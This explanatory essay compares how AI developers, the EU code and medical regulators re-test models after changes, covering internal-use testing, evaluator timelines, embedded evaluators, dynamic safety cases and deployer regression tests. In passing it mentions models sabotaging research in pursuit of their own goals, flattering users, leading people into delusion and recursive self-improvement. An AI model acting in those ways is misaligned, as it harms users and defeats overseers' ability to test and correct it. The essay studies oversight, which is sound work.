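The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relied on triggers. It covered new frontier models and significant changes to how OpenAI deployed an existing one, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights. A change counted if it meant that the existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applied. The first version, from 2023, had included a more than twofold increase in effective compute as a trigger.

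Google DeepMind also began with numerical triggers for re-testing. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the September 2025 version, the trigger for another risk assessment was a meaningful new capability or a material increase in performance.

All three companies therefore moved away from numerical compute triggers towards judgements about whether a change was significant. This lets them account for a new tool that adds a dangerous ability without extra training. However, outsiders can't check whether a company overlooked a "significant" change in the same way that they could, in principle, check whether it missed a fourfold increase in compute.

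### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines all three designs. It is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Under its safety chapter, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why a model's systemic risks are acceptable.

The developer has to update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. This could happen because of further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, or evidence that the original evaluations were less valid than they seemed. If the developer is planning such a change, it should update the report first.

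For a developer's most capable models, the code also requires updates at least every six months. There are exceptions, for instance when the model hasn't changed or when the developer will release a more capable one within a month. A developer whose model hasn't changed still has to watch for the other triggers.

The code also requires developers to monitor their models after release. They collect evidence from sources such as user feedback and incident reports, and give independent evaluators access to the models. They have to report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

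In the United States, California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the law also require regular risk reports and a published review by at least one independent evaluator. Requiring regular reports would add evidence about older models that people still use.

### The comparison with medical devices

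Medical regulators have longer experience than AI regulators with products that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer of a device that uses AI describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, what result each must achieve, and what the benefits and risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

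For example, a company might sell software that detects tumours in scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. A change outside the plan, such as detecting fractures, could need a new application. After approval, manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, usually within 30 days.

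This would suit an AI product with one narrow purpose, but the company selling the product often doesn't control the model inside it. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a provider's new version can alter a regulated product's behaviour without any visible change to the product's own code. A significant shift may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator. The company can't plan for changes it doesn't know about, so it would need to pin the model version or get the provider to agree to announce changes in advance.

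The comparison works less well for the general model itself. A test set of tumours covers most of what the scan software is for, but no test set covers everything people do with a chatbot. An update that makes the chatbot better at programming may also change how it responds to somebody in distress, and a plan based on programming tests would allow that update. People also try to defeat a model's safeguards and share their methods, a problem that tumour detection doesn't have.

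Harm from a general model may also be harder to trace than harm from a medical device. A hospital usually knows which device it used on an injured patient. But a person led into a delusion by a chatbot may never report it, and the victim of a cyberattack may not know that the attacker used a model. A low number of reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a general model than for a medical device.

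### Testing before internal use

Another difference is that an AI model can do harm before anyone sells it, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent that harm. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing tied to public release suits products such as cars and toys, whose main danger is to the customer. A powerful model can also endanger the public while it is still inside the company, because thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals of its own, for example by sabotaging research.

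METR therefore wants developers to forecast capabilities before training and to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use. It also recommends tighter security, monitoring of internal use and more openness about unreleased models. It still considers pre-release tests necessary.

Later events support the argument. OpenAI paused its long-running model in 2026 after failures during internal use, so a test scheduled for public release would have come too late. Anthropic's rules now cover some models in internal use, and the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* includes a section on reviewing models before internal deployment.

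Testing a model earlier makes the results less useful to people who rely on them later. If testers finish in June, before internal use begins, and the company releases the model in September, the results are already three months old at release. By then the company may also have trained the model further and added filters and tools. A developer that runs its only round of tests earlier would protect its staff and the public sooner, but would know less about the product it releases. It needs one round before internal use and another on the finished system.

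### Waiting periods and short deadlines

Anthropic has also introduced an observation period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legal limits on how fast AI improves AI. As a first step, if a model advances the frontier, the company will not use it for capabilities research during "the first 14 days after training". Amodei says this will prevent the tightest loop of self-improvement and give researchers more time to study each model (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*).

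The 14-day wait limits one kind of exposure while evidence accumulates, but it doesn't cover other internal uses or commit Anthropic to completing any particular test. By the AI Security Institute's estimates, two weeks is enough for automated tests and perhaps for the middle tier, but not for the deepest assessments. Amodei acknowledges that the wait is much shorter than the 60 days or more he proposes for the law. Constantin reports that Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may extend it.

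Reece thinks even a 14-day wait would limit the recursive part of self-improvement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would add 84 days. The reliability of evaluations depends more on whether testers can finish their work during each wait and whether the company would act on a bad result.

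Outside testers have often had even less time before a public release. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used an AI model to collect the published figures and spot-checked them:

- METR had access to a version of GPT-4.5 for 7 days in early 2025, and spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 that summer.
- The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model, because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time.
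- SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had 8 days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

The list includes only disclosed durations, so it may not represent the whole industry. It also quotes the EU's code, which describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. That is four weeks, longer than any of these periods. Although a short test produces a recent result, that result may be a poor starting point.

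### Evaluators inside the companies

Testers who work inside a company all year can spread their testing beyond the week before a release. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR and Apollo Research.

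Embedded evaluators can see a model before its release and watch how staff use it. They can also learn of a change to the system when it happens, so a new test can start that day. Outside testers have to infer the change from the model's output.

Readers outside the company benefit less, because they can't see all the evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could help other developers. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication, which makes their results older by the time anybody else reads them.

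Access alone is also not enough to track change over time. EconoTimes reports Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Evaluators who ask different questions each quarter may understand the company well and still be unable to tell whether a misbehaviour rate has risen.

### Safety cases that update with new data

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In other industries, engineers usually write one before deployment and seldom revise it. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues propose software that helps developers keep the argument up to date. They adapt the idea from self-driving cars, where companies attach measurable safety indicators to the claims in a safety case.

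Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe to release because it can't carry out a serious cyberattack. The argument might depend on two claims: that the model scores below 40% on a hacking test, and that no public software raises that score. The developer would attach an indicator to each claim. If a new harness raised the score to 45%, the system would mark the first claim as broken, along with every conclusion that depended on it. Staff would then have to find other evidence or add safeguards.

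This method links continuous measurement to a trigger and shows which decisions a new result affects. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a template for a safety case about hacking, so they have not shown that it works for a deployed model. They also stress that the first version of the argument has to be right, because indicators can only detect the failure of assumptions that someone wrote down. If the safety case for the GPT-4o update had contained no claim about flattery, for example, none of its indicators would have changed.

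### What deploying companies can do

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model can't see most of this evidence, but it can control when it adopts a new version. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, treat a model update like an update to any other software from a supplier. With a pinned version, their method comes down to four steps:

1. Write down what the product needs from the model and set a threshold for each requirement. In their example of a programming assistant, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and security tests must find no violations.
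2. Build a regression set, a fixed collection of prompts that the company reuses for every version. Group the prompts by the kind of risk, so that a good average can't hide a failure in one area.
3. Run the set several times on the new version and record the model's name and the date.
4. Adopt the update only if every group meets its threshold. Otherwise, change the prompts, switch to another model or stay on the old version.

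These tests can keep a failing version out of use only if the old version stays available. If the company uses a model name that the provider redirects to newer versions, the tests can detect a change only after customers have begun to receive it. Pinning a version only postpones the work of testing a replacement, because providers eventually retire old versions. A company that starts testing when it receives the retirement notice may have to adopt a model that fails the tests.

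Chishti and colleagues tried the method by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Code for databases and logins stayed stable, while structured output often changed between models. Some models returned empty results, and one wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python. Any of these failures might break a product, but a customer who looked only at overall correctness could have missed them.

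The trial also shows how easily chance can mislead a small test. One function passed every test with Sonnet 4 but failed a test the next day, and the researchers thought this suggested that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and found that some prompts passed in one run and failed in another. Five passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. To be 95% confident that a model passes more than 95% of the time, a company would need 59 passes in a row.

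Strict thresholds cause the opposite problem, blocking harmless updates. If a gate has ten groups of tests and a harmless update has a 5% chance of failing each one, the gate will block about 40% of such updates. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition, and that running such tests continuously adds cost and complexity. A small company could reduce the cost by running a cheap check of the endpoint every day and the full set of tests only before an update or after an alarm.

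### When a model can't be withdrawn

All these rules depend on somebody being able to act on a bad result. For a hosted model, the provider can restore an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o within days. METR notes that taking a model off a public endpoint stops outsiders from misusing it there, but somebody could still steal the weights from the company.

The developer of an open model can only publish a warning and stop offering the download, so nobody would have to follow an expiry date. Re-testing can still help defenders prepare and help the developer decide whether to release the next model. But the developer has to base the decision to publish the weights on a forecast that covers as long as people may use them, which is much harder to make than one for the six months until the next report.

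### Publishing forecasts with their results

None of the company rules described here requires a developer to predict how a model will behave and later publish how accurate the prediction was. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4, but as a research project.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the company's old goals with their target dates and outcomes. In February 2026, the company had "moderate confidence" that by 1 January 2027 it could build an internal method for breaking its own safeguards that matched or exceeded everything its bug bounty participants could find. It declared the goal complete on 6 October. The prediction and its result are public, but they concern the company's own work, and the company judged the outcome. "Moderate confidence" is also too vague to score, since it could mean 50% or 80%.

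Anthropic's policy already requires each Risk Report to look back at changes in its safeguards, decisions to use models internally and goals it missed. That section could also list the misbehaviour rates Anthropic had predicted for each model, the dates each prediction covered and the rates Anthropic later measured. With two to four reports a year, readers could soon compare forecasts at several lead times.
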